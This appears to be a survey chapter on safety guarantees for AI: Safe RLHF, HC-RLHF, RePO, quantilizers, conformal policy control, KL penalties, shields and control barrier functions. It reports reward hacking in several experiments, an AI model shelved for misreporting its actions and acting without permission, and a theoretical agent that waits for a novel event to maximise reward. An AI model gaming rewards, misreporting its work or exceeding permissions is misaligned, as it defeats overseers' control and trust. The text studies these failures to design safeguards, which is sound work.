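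Developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to score the language model's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns scores that predict their choices. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly. A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict when a user asks for help with something dangerous.

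Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, separates them. People say which answer is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful. The first set of judgments trains a reward model r and the second a cost model C. The cost model assumes that the probability of people judging answer A more harmful than answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(C(A) − C(B)))

so a difference of 2 in cost means that 88 per cent of judgments should go against A. The language model is then trained to maximise its average reward while keeping its average cost at or below zero and staying close to the model it started from.

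Comparisons alone cannot determine where zero should be on the cost scale, because adding the same number to every cost leaves the differences unchanged. Safe RLHF therefore also uses labels marking each answer as harmful or harmless, and trains the cost model to score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below.

Safe RLHF enforces its limit with a multiplier that changes during training. Chittepu and colleagues point out that the method does not guarantee how likely the finished model is to meet the limit on new prompts.

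### Adding a test: HC-RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues' method, High-Confidence Safe RLHF or HC-RLHF, adds the missing guarantee. It first sets aside some of the prompts for a final test. On the rest, it trains the language model to maximise reward subject to a deliberately pessimistic limit,

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ

where τ is the user's limit on average cost. The factor K depends on δ, the number of answers in each training batch and the number of held-out prompts.

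The training margin can be far larger than the final test requires. With a δ of 0.1, batches of 128 answers and 4,000 held-out prompts, the published formula gives a K of about 0.5. If costs have a standard deviation of 10, the training target is an average cost about 5 points below τ, but passing the test requires an average only about 0.2 points below it.

The trained model then answers the held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and HC-RLHF returns the model only if a t-test puts the upper bound on its average cost at or below τ. (The printed pseudocode compares the bound with zero, which is correct only when τ is zero.)

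The theorem states that HC-RLHF has at most a δ probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds τ. The proof and its assumptions are the same as for other Seldonian algorithms that use the t-test.

Chittepu and colleagues tested HC-RLHF on three small open models with about 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama 3.2-3B. They then used a version of GPT-4 to compare the resulting Llama model's answers to 100 new prompts with those of one trained by Safe RLHF. GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answer more harmless on 46 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29, with the rest tied. It rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful on 55 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 30.

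To check the guarantee, HC-RLHF was run 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with a τ of zero and a δ of 0.1. None of the 30 models exceeded the limit on a large separate set of prompts. If the trials were independent, an algorithm that failed one time in ten would get this result only about 4 per cent of the time. But they were not fully independent, because the training sets were resampled from the same data. The result is also stronger evidence for the cautious training than for the safety test, because every candidate passed the test and it never had to stop an unsafe model.

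A second experiment compared the two methods on Llama 3.2-3B at five limits, with 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for the test.

| Limit on average cost, τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF met the limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| HC-RLHF met the limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each entry comes from a single trial, and Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that one trial is too few to establish a failure rate. The pattern is still expected, because Safe RLHF aims for the limit itself and HC-RLHF aims well below it. As with Fairlearn, a developer could also run the held-out test on a Safe RLHF model, though at the strict limits it would probably return No Solution Found.

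### What passing the test certifies

Passing the test shows only that, with the stated confidence, the model's average cost is acceptable according to one cost model on one distribution of prompts.

The limit applies to the average cost, so the final test can pass the model described earlier, which gives 99 answers with a cost of −1 for every answer with a cost of 90. The pessimistic constraint would push training away from this model because its costs vary so much. But with a τ of zero, a δ of 0.1 and 100,000 held-out prompts, the model would pass the final test about 97 per cent of the time.

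In HC-RLHF, Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on comparisons and leave out the terms that Safe RLHF uses to separate harmful from harmless answers. This training does not set zero as the boundary between the two, so a user cannot assume that a τ of zero means "harmless on average". A developer would have to check some answers near the limit by hand to find out what the limit means. The cost model can also misjudge an answer, and the guarantee does not cover such errors.

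Nor does it cover a change in the prompts after release, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge.

### Limits on each prompt

Peng and colleagues build their stricter rule, under which harmless answers cannot offset harmful ones, into a training method called RePO. In each training batch, RePO separates the answers with a cost of at most zero from the rest. It trains the model only to be more helpful on the first group, and to balance helpfulness against lower cost on the second. The weight on cost rises, up to a cap, whenever a batch contains a harmful answer, and it never falls.

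RePO does not use an ordinary multiplier because the zero-gap theorem requires a policy that meets the constraint with some margin, and no policy can do so when RePO counts negative costs as zero.

The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF on two models. "Safe" means that an answer's cost was at most zero or that GPT-4 judged it safe. The last column gives the change in average reward from the starting model.

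| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.2 | 44% | 24% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 91% | 51% | −0.7 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.9 | 96% | 72% | +1.0 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.5 | 42% | 22% | – |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 77% | 46% | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.4 | 91% | 69% | +0.2 |

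The Safe RLHF rows show that a model can have a low average cost and still give many harmful answers. The Llama model's average cost was almost 7 points below the limit, yet the cost model scored nearly a quarter of its answers as harmful. RePO reduced that share to under 9 per cent without making the model less helpful. GPT-4's lower figures come largely from different prompts, so the gap between the two "safe" columns does not measure how often the judges disagree.

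RePO's goal is stricter than HC-RLHF's, but it has no confidence bound, and 4 to 9 per cent of answers still broke the limit. A developer could combine the two ideas by training with RePO and then testing the share of harmful answers on held-out prompts. The better of the two RePO models, with 3.9 per cent of answers over the limit, would give about 39 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts. That is one too many to certify a rate of at most 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, because the exact binomial test allows only 38. With 10,000 prompts, the same model would pass easily.

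Many methods still limit only an average, as *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) applies a fixed penalty only when the average cost of a training batch is over the limit, so harmless answers in the batch can offset harmful ones. RAD, a 2026 method by Chittepu and colleagues, is a compromise that *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes as a constraint on the distribution of costs. In the usual form of such a constraint, the share of answers above any given cost may not exceed the share for a reference model. Many mild answers could then not offset a rare but terrible kind, unless the reference model gave that kind just as often.

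### How a company decides not to release a model

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report, says that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described the model as more deceptive than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and more inclined to press on with a task without asking permission. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* adds that the model sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe.

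This resembles a safety test because the company measured the model against a standard and withheld the model when it fell short. The comparison with a predecessor also resembles the insulin constraint. But neither report gives a numerical limit, a number of trials or a failure probability, and OpenAI is not known to have stated a confidence bound for the decision.

A formal rule that a new model be "no worse than before" could be much stricter than it sounds. Suppose the old model misreports its actions in 20 of 1,000 test tasks, and the rule accepts a new model only if a test shows with 95 per cent confidence that it misreports no more often. The new model then passes only if it misreports in about 10 or fewer of its own 1,000 tasks. A model that misreports at exactly the same rate as the old one would fail about 95 per cent of the time. The company would probably want to allow a small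 increase, and would have to choose its size before seeing the results.

It would also have to decide how to handle competing aims. Jain described a trade-off between staying within the scope of a task and avoiding "laziness", where a model stops at the first obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. With a constraint on scope, greater persistence could not make up for too many unauthorised actions.

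OpenAI's published plans rely on more than a single test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) combines alignment tests with sandboxes, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring after release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposes safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about risk like those that other safety-critical industries use. A confidence bound could be part of that evidence. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is hard.

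## Guarantees from staying close to trusted behaviour

The safety tests described so far require someone to define and measure a harm. A developer who can't do that can still limit harm by keeping a new policy close to a baseline that is already in use or otherwise trusted. If no action is more than β times as likely under the new policy as under the baseline, the new policy's expected harm is at most β times the baseline's.

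The proof takes one line. Let C(a) be the harm that action a causes, which is zero or more. Then

Σ p_new(a) C(a) ≤ Σ β p_base(a) C(a) = β × (the baseline's expected harm)

The bound holds whatever C measures, so it covers every harm at once, including harms that nobody has thought of. A looser condition wouldn't guarantee this, because if the new policy makes some action more than β times as likely, the bound fails for any harm that only that action causes.

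### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent based on this bound in 2015. Her quantilizer, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), ranks the baseline's actions by how well they score on the objective and picks one at random from the best fraction q. The baseline might be the range of actions a person would take in the same situation.

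With q = 0.01, the quantilizer takes only actions in the top 1 per cent, and takes each of them 100 times as often as the baseline does. In general, this factor is β = 1/q. If the baseline causes some disaster once in 100,000 actions, the quantilizer causes it at most once in 1,000.

To build a quantilizer with q = 0.01, a developer can draw 1,000 actions from the baseline, score them all, and pick one of the best ten at random. An action with baseline probability p appears 1,000p times on average, and each copy has at most a one in ten chance of being picked, so the probability of choosing that action is at most 100p.

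The disaster rate reaches one in 1,000 only if all the disastrous actions are in the highest-scoring 1 per cent. If they score no better or worse than other actions, the rate stays at one in 100,000. But a flawed objective can give them the highest scores. Exploiting a flaw in the scoring to get a high score is called reward hacking. An agent that simply maximises its score will do this whenever it scores best, no matter how rarely the baseline would.

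The table shows what a smaller q buys if the baseline's scores follow a normal distribution and its disaster rate is one in 100,000.

| Fraction q | Average score, in standard deviations above the baseline's | Highest possible disaster rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 1 in 100 |

Each further step adds less to the score but still multiplies the possible harm by ten. A quantilizer achieves the highest average score possible under the same limit, that no action's probability may exceed p/q, because it gives the highest-scoring actions exactly that probability until the total reaches one.

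The baseline's safety therefore determines how far a user can optimise. A user who will accept one disaster in 1,000 actions can set q to 0.01 if the baseline's rate is one in 100,000. If the baseline's rate is one in 2,000, q can't go below 0.5, and the average score rises by only 0.8 standard deviations. When the harm is severe, imitating people who are usually careful leaves little room for improvement.

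### Many steps

The bound weakens quickly when an agent quantilizes one decision after another. Suppose a system prescribes one drug on each of two days. The baseline prescribes drug A on the first day 1 per cent of the time and, independently, drug B on the second day 1 per cent of the time, so one patient in 10,000 receives both. Each drug is harmless alone, but the two are dangerous together. If A and B score best, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 prescribes both to everyone. Each choice is then 100 times as likely as under the baseline, but the combination is 10,000 times as likely.

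Over T steps the ratio can reach (1/q)^T, because the ratios at each step multiply, as they do in importance sampling.

One solution is to rank whole plans instead of single actions, which keeps the ratio at 1/q however long the plan is. But the agent then has to spread that ratio over all its steps, so with 100 steps and a ratio of 100, it can make each action only about 5 per cent more likely on average.

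Another is to assume that each step does its own harm regardless of the other steps, and that these harms add up. Quantilizing every step then multiplies the total harm by at most 1/q. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends this idea to Markov decision processes, treating the unknown harm as an extra penalty in the reward, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. The additivity assumption rules out harms like the drug combination, where the damage depends on how the choices combine.

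### Lost benefits

The bound limits harm but does not guarantee any benefit. Suppose 2 per cent of a surgeon's operations kill the patient and many more save a life. A quantilizer that ranks operations by speed and picks from the fastest tenth could kill up to 20 per cent of patients, and the fast operations might save nobody. MIRI lists this among the method's weaknesses, saying quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

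Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states precisely when quantilizing gives a performance guarantee. He splits the true reward into the part that the objective measures and the part it leaves out. If the missing part can be arbitrarily bad but has an upper limit, quantilizing gives the best guaranteed performance. If it has no limit in either direction, plain imitation gives the best guarantee, and quantilizing has none.

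Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed objectives, training them to imitate the best-scoring human demonstrations.

| Task | Flawed objective | What an agent trained to maximise it did |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a car out of a valley | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish |
| Making a one-legged robot hop | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
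| Playing video pinball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers indefinitely |

In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better on the true goal than the maximiser. They did worse than plain imitation in two tasks and clearly better only in hopping, with q = 0.01. Pinball was the only task for which the theory gave any guarantee, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation there. Carey points out that a trained network only approximates a quantilizer, so the guarantee may not apply to it.

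### Conformal risk control

A user who can measure harm on some past cases can use those measurements to choose the limit β instead of guessing. The method for doing this comes from conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues designed for a simpler problem (*Conformal Risk Control*, 2022).

The method starts with a trained model and a single setting that controls how cautious its output is. In one example, the model marks the pixels of a medical image that belong to a polyp, a growth in the gut. A more cautious setting marks more pixels. The loss is the share of the polyp that the model misses, which never rises as the setting becomes more cautious.

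Suppose there are n past cases with known answers, no loss can exceed B, and the user wants an average loss of at most α on new cases. The method picks the least cautious setting for which

(sum of the n losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra B is the largest possible loss on the next case, whose actual loss is unknown. With 1,000 past images, a B of 1 and an α of 10 per cent, the model's average miss rate on those images can be at most 9.91 per cent.

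To see why this works, suppose the user could also see the next case. The user would pick the least cautious setting with an average loss of at most α over all n + 1 cases. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely, the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is at most α. The real method assumes the next case will have the highest possible loss, so it picks a setting that is at least as cautious, and the loss is no higher.

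The method needs little data because it bounds only the average loss. It allows a loss of up to 9.91 per cent on the same 1,000 images, whereas Hoeffding's inequality, with a δ of 0.05, would allow at most 6.1 per cent. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed 9.87 per cent of polyp pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. It therefore missed more than 10 per cent in many of the splits, although some of that variation comes from testing on only 781 images.

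*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) also assumes that the trained model stays fixed while the user chooses the setting, and that the most cautious setting always meets the target.

The proof also assumes that more caution never increases the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this assumption, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to B. Some common measures of loss violate it. Suppose a filter removes a chatbot's less confident claims, and the loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false. A stricter filter might remove true claims and keep a confident false one, which raises the loss.

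*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) replaces the condition with stability, a measure of how little the loss changes when one case is removed from the data. The average loss can then exceed α by at most an amount that depends on the instability. *Conformal Policy Control* gives a related result for a search that starts from the most cautious setting and relaxes it only while the estimated loss stays within the limit.

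The paper's first experiment tests this search on GPT-3.5-Turbo's medical answers, which GPT-4o had broken into separate claims. Across 25 random splits, the filter kept the average share of false claims at or below each target. It kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, and often many more. One of them, Learn then Test, is stricter because it offers a high-probability guarantee.

### Conformal policy control

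In the medical experiment, the setting controls a filter on finished answers. Drew Prinster and colleagues' conformal policy control uses the setting to limit how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. The user needs a safe policy whose average harm is at most α, records of what it did, and a new policy optimised for reward. The method blends the two by making each action's probability proportional to

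min(p_new, β × p_safe)

and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 100 per cent. Suppose there are three actions, and action C causes harm one time in ten while the others are harmless.

| | Safe policy | β = 1 | β = 10 | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 90% | 50% | 33% | 10% |
| Action B | 9% | 45% | 33% | 10% |
| Action C | 1% | 5% | 33% | 80% |
| Rate of harm | 0.1% | 0.5% | 3.3% | 8% |

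A very small β gives the safe policy and a very large one gives the new policy. Rescaling can raise the likelihood ratio above β. With β = 1, for example, action C is five times as likely as under the safe policy. This doesn't undermine the method, which estimates the harm of the rescaled policy.

If the user accepts a 1 per cent rate of harm, the best β here is about 2.2, but the user doesn't know how dangerous C is. The method therefore finds β from the safe policy's records, reweighted by likelihood ratios as in importance sampling. It starts with the smallest β and raises it in steps. At each one it estimates the harm of the blended policy, adding a worst-case allowance for the next action. It stops when the estimate exceeds α and uses the previous β.

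To act, the system draws an action from the new policy and keeps it with probability

min(1, β × p_safe / p_new)

If the system rejects the action, it draws again, a method called rejection sampling. In the example with β = 1, the system keeps every A, nine in ten Bs and one in 80 Cs. It rejects four fifths of its draws, so safety requires extra computing, but the user can change α without retraining anything.

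The theorem limits the average harm to

α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one record changes. With an α of 0.2, a B of 1 and an ε of 0.05, the limit is 0.24. The theorem also assumes that the safe policy really is safe and that the situations the system meets don't change. And it requires exact weights, which are too expensive to compute over many rounds, so the experiments use approximations.

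In the second experiment, a policy chose which records to add to a model's training data. The model predicted robot-arm movements, aircraft noise or use of healthcare, depending on the dataset. An artificial rule forbade some of the records. Conformal policy control kept the rate of forbidden choices at the target of 20 per cent in all three datasets while the model's errors fell. In some cases the model became more accurate than it did with an unrestricted policy.

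In the third experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters designed sequences of 32 symbols, a stand-in for designing proteins. Without control, more than 80 per cent of its designs soon broke the rules of the task. With control, the failure rate followed the user's target. When that target was above 60 per cent, the designs were also slightly better than without control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A target that high is reasonable when a failure only wastes an attempt, but few people would accept it if a failure meant an injury. The sequences were also much shorter than most chatbot answers, which can have very large likelihood ratios.

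### Certifying a policy or regulating it

A Seldonian algorithm that tested the new policy in the table would probably return No Solution Found, because an 8 per cent rate of harm is far above the 1 per cent limit. Conformal policy control can still use that policy by rejecting most of its attempts at C. *Conformal Policy Control* calls this the greatest difference between the two approaches.

A designer could narrow this difference by combining the two approaches: listing several values of β in advance, then testing the blended policies on held-out records from the smallest β upwards, as in the ordered version of Learn then Test. This would take more data, but the user would get a high-probability guarantee about the policy actually in use, instead of only an average one.

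Both guarantees average over situations, so a dosing policy could meet a 1 per cent limit on harm overall while harming one rare type of patient far more often.

### Limits on divergence

Developers of language models usually restrain them with a different measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy and a baseline it is

KL = Σ p_new(a) ln(p_new(a) / p_base(a))

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio over the new policy's actions, measured in nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a ratio of 100 for every action it takes, so its divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

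In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the algorithm maximises the average score from a reward model minus a penalty of λ times the new model's divergence from the original model. The reward model was trained on answers like the original model's, so its scores are less reliable for very different answers. The penalty is meant to keep the new model's answers within the range where the scores can be trusted.

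A limit on the ratio also limits the divergence, but not the other way round, because the divergence is an average. Suppose a policy copies the baseline three times in four and otherwise takes a dangerous action that the baseline takes once in 100 million. Its divergence is about 4 nats, less than the quantilizer's. But it takes the dangerous action a quarter of the time, whereas the quantilizer would take it at most once in a million.

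A divergence limit gives one firm guarantee. If the baseline would never take an action, the new policy can't take it either, because its divergence would be infinite. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show that another common measure, total variation distance, works much worse. Under a limit on that distance, only the actions that maximise the reward become more likely, which is what a developer fears when the reward is flawed.

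### Rare answers with enormous scores

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail if the reward model sometimes makes extreme errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the score of an answer as its true value plus an error, and ask how often the original model's answers have very large errors. The errors are heavy-tailed if the probability that an error exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

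Suppose errors have a heavy-tailed distribution in which the probability of an error above x is 1/x². One answer in a trillion then has an error above a million. A new policy could give such answers once in 10,000 times and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by about 100, but 9,999 in every 10,000 answers would be unchanged, so the answers would be no better. The divergence would be less than 0.002 nats. With rarer and more extreme errors, the same rise in score is possible at a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

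This doesn't work when errors are light-tailed. If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 100 requires a divergence of at least 5,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the best policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. They concede that errors and true value are probably not independent in practice.

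To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model and 16,000 chatbot-written texts with one of them. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring text 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of average reward. So these models don't seem to allow the failure, though future ones might.

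The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the failure is more likely when developers hold the divergence at a fixed level, since a policy can then raise its score by making its rare bad answers more extreme. Putting an upper limit on the reward would prevent the failure. Limiting the likelihood ratio would also prevent it, because the policy in the example makes its extreme answers 100 million times as likely as before.

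### When the baseline is only a prediction

Cohen and colleagues describe a different problem, which can occur even if the divergence stays small. The baseline for a language model is usually a model trained to predict what people write. Those people may be trustworthy, but the baseline can still assign some probability to things they would never do.

Suppose a person would never press a certain button, and the predictive model gives a 0.5 per cent chance that they will. The model still predicts the person well, since the person's divergence from it is only 0.005 nats. A new policy that also presses the button 0.5 per cent of the time has zero divergence from the model, but its divergence from the person is infinite.

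Their argument has four premises:

- In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor can't rule out many actions that the person would never take.
- A reinforcement learning agent can find these actions and make them much more likely.
- Policies that earn nearly the highest possible reward are simple, in the sense that a short computer program can describe them.
- A good predictor favours simple explanations, so it is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour.

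They prove a theorem about an idealised predictor that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. One explanation is that the person will behave as usual until some new event happens and then start maximising the agent's reward. Until the event happens, the data can't count against this explanation. If it takes 100 bits more to write down than the true one, the predictor gives it about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times as much weight. The agent can therefore wait for the event and then maximise its reward for the rest of its life, while diverging from the predictor by a total of only about 100 bits, or 69 nats. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before remain possible.

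A ratio limit of 100 over the agent's whole life would keep the probability of this switch below one in 10²⁷, whereas with a KL limit of ln 100 it could reach about 7 per cent. But a quantilizer that imitates people has a milder form of the same problem, because its harm is limited to 1/q times that of the predictive model, and the model may cause more harm than the people would.

To test the idea, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in written conversations. Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and also served as the baseline. The agent was rewarded based on how positive the student's replies sounded, and could diverge from the baseline only by a fixed total amount in each 256-token conversation.

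With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its budget to establish the silence and almost none to continue it. With 10 nats, it stayed silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89 per cent of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85 per cent.

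If a baseline does something once in 22,000 conversations, a policy that always does it diverges from the baseline by about 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. They conclude that the agent was probably further from real human behaviour than from the baseline's model of it. With the same total divergence budget, silences were at least as frequent in longer conversations, so a small divergence per token gives little reassurance.

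The experiment supports only part of the argument. Silence is simple, but not because it earns a high reward, so the third premise remains untested. The predictor in the theorem also cannot be built. Cohen and colleagues reply that it represents extremely careful reasoning, and that a problem with it should worry anyone making predictors more careful.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic baseline. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and assigns each action the lowest probability found in any of those models. Suppose one model predicts a 70 per cent chance of action A and 30 per cent of B, and another predicts 50 per cent each. The pessimistic baseline assigns 50 per cent to A and 30 per cent to B. The remaining 20 per cent is the chance that it asks a person what to do.

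If the true model of the person is in the set, the baseline never makes an action more likely than the person would. Any policy within a given divergence of this baseline is also within that divergence of the person, and cannot do anything the person would never do. The set can be made large enough to include the true model with any required probability below 1, as long as the true model was among those considered at the start. The imitator asks for help less and less often.

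Nobody has tested this proposal, because computing the baseline exactly is infeasible. Several separately trained models might approximate it, but where mistakes could be catastrophic, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this approximation without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. The method also needs people available to answer, and it may prevent a very capable system from using good strategies that no person would think of.

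### Divergence penalties in newer training

Some developers now use much weaker KL penalties, or none, when they train models to reason. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 set the penalty's weight to 0.001, and that DAPO, a popular training method, has no KL penalty.

Huang and colleagues tested whether a stronger penalty would help a mathematics model whose results on new problems got worse as training continued. They resumed training from the model's best version, using that version as the baseline, and tried different penalty weights. Weights of up to 0.1 only delayed the decline. A weight of 1 prevented it, but the model also stopped improving.

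This experiment doesn't directly test either argument about flawed rewards, because its rewards were correct, depending on whether the answer was right. It shows another gap in the penalty. KL divergence, measured in this direction, heavily penalises a model for doing things the baseline rarely does, but only lightly for abandoning most of what the baseline does. The model could therefore narrow its methods to a few shortcuts with little penalty. Huang and colleagues got steadier improvement by adding correct solutions from the baseline to the training data.

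## Guarantees that cover every run

Staying close to a baseline limits how often a disaster can happen, but it still allows any disaster the baseline sometimes causes. Some harms require the strictest guarantee described earlier, that no run ever includes them. A designer needs a model of what can follow each action to give this guarantee. A computer can then find every situation in which the harm is unavoidable and keep the agent out of those situations.

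### Shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) builds a shield from a rule in temporal logic and a simplified model of the environment. Temporal logic adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The model lists which states can follow each action.

Suppose an agent steers a boat down a river, drawn as a grid of five rows (A to E, from north to south) and five columns. At every step the current carries the boat one column east, and the agent can keep the boat in its row or move it one row north or south. A weir blocks column 5 in rows A to D. The only gap is at E5, and the water beyond it is calm. The rule is "always not at the weir".

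The computation works backwards from the harm. It first marks every cell from which all moves end at the weir. It then repeatedly marks every cell from which all moves end at the weir or in a marked cell, until there are no new cells to mark.

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safe | Lost (round 3) | Lost (round 2) | Lost (round 1) | Weir |
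| B | Safe | Safe | Lost (round 2) | Lost (round 1) | Weir |
| C | Safe | Safe | Safe | Lost (round 1) | Weir |
| D | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Weir |
| E | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Gap |

A boat at A2 is three steps from the weir but can no longer avoid it, because in three moves it can get no further south than row D.

Computer scientists treat this as a game between the agent and its environment. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) defines the winning region as the set of states from which some strategy always wins. In the boat example, these are the cells marked safe. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) explains that the strategy has to work whatever the environment does. A boat at A1 needs to turn south four times in four steps. If a gust of wind might cancel one of those turns, A1 is outside the winning region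 too, even if the gust never comes.

Without the gust, the shield permits any action that leads to a safe cell. At A1, B2, C3 and D4, it permits only a turn south. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) distinguishes two designs. One gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, and the other checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. Both keep the boat off the weir because it starts in the winning region, every cell there has at least one move that stays inside, and the shield allows only those moves. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that outside the region no strategy can ensure that the agent keeps the rule. A shield therefore can't guarantee that a boat starting at A2 will stay off the weir.

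A shield doesn't depend on how the agent learns, so it can protect a neural network that nobody understands. In most of the experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, agents with a shield learned better. Because a shield checks every action, it can also limit how bad the worst moment of a run gets. A penalty may fail to do this no matter how heavily it is weighted.

The shield's main weakness is that its model can be wrong. If a fallen tree blocks D4 and the map leaves it out, the shield forces every boat at C3 into the tree. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* treats this weakness as unavoidable because, when the permitted actions depend on the state, nobody can know which ones to permit without at least an approximate model.

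### Control barrier functions

Marking cells becomes impractical when a system has many continuous variables. Dividing each variable into 100 intervals gives 10,000 cells for a car's position and speed, and 10²⁴ cells for a robot arm with six joints, each with an angle and a speed.

Control engineers avoid the grid by finding a single function h that measures the margin of safety. It must be negative in every state they want to exclude. In every state x where h(x) is zero or more, the controller must also have some available action that makes

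dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but the rate at which it shrinks has to fall as the margin does. After time t it is at least h(0)e^(−αt), so a margin that starts at zero or more never becomes negative. A function with this property is a control barrier function.

Take a car approaching a wall at speed v, whose brakes can slow it by b metres per second every second. Distance alone makes a poor h, because a fast car close to the wall may be unable to stop. A better choice is the distance that would be left after full braking:

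h = distance − v²/2b

If a is the car's acceleration, negative when it brakes, then dh/dt = −v(1 + a/b). Full braking (a = −b) makes dh/dt zero, so the car can always meet the condition. Rearranging the condition gives the highest acceleration it allows, b(αh/v − 1). The table shows this limit for a car travelling at 20 metres per second, with b = 5 and α = 0.5.

| Distance to the wall | h | What the condition allows |
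|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | Accelerating by up to 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | Holding the speed, or braking |
| 60 m | 20 m | Braking by at least 2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | Full braking only |

The driver or a learned policy can do anything within these limits. A controller overrides only actions that break them, and it does so gradually instead of braking hard at 40 metres.

Finding h is the hard part. Samari and colleagues point out that most nonlinear systems may still be safe when the search for h fails. They also describe a version for systems with random disturbances, which bounds the probability of harm but does not rule it out. For example, suppose a function B is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state and never rises on average. If B starts at 0.01, the chance that the system ever becomes unsafe is at most 1 per cent.

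The proof for the car also depends on b. On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared. A car that starts to brake 40 metres from the wall, as the table permits, would then hit it at about 9 metres per second.

### World model, specification and verifier

David Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of assurance to AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches that share three components. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the boat example, the map is the world model, the rule about the weir is the safety specification, and the backward computation is the verifier.

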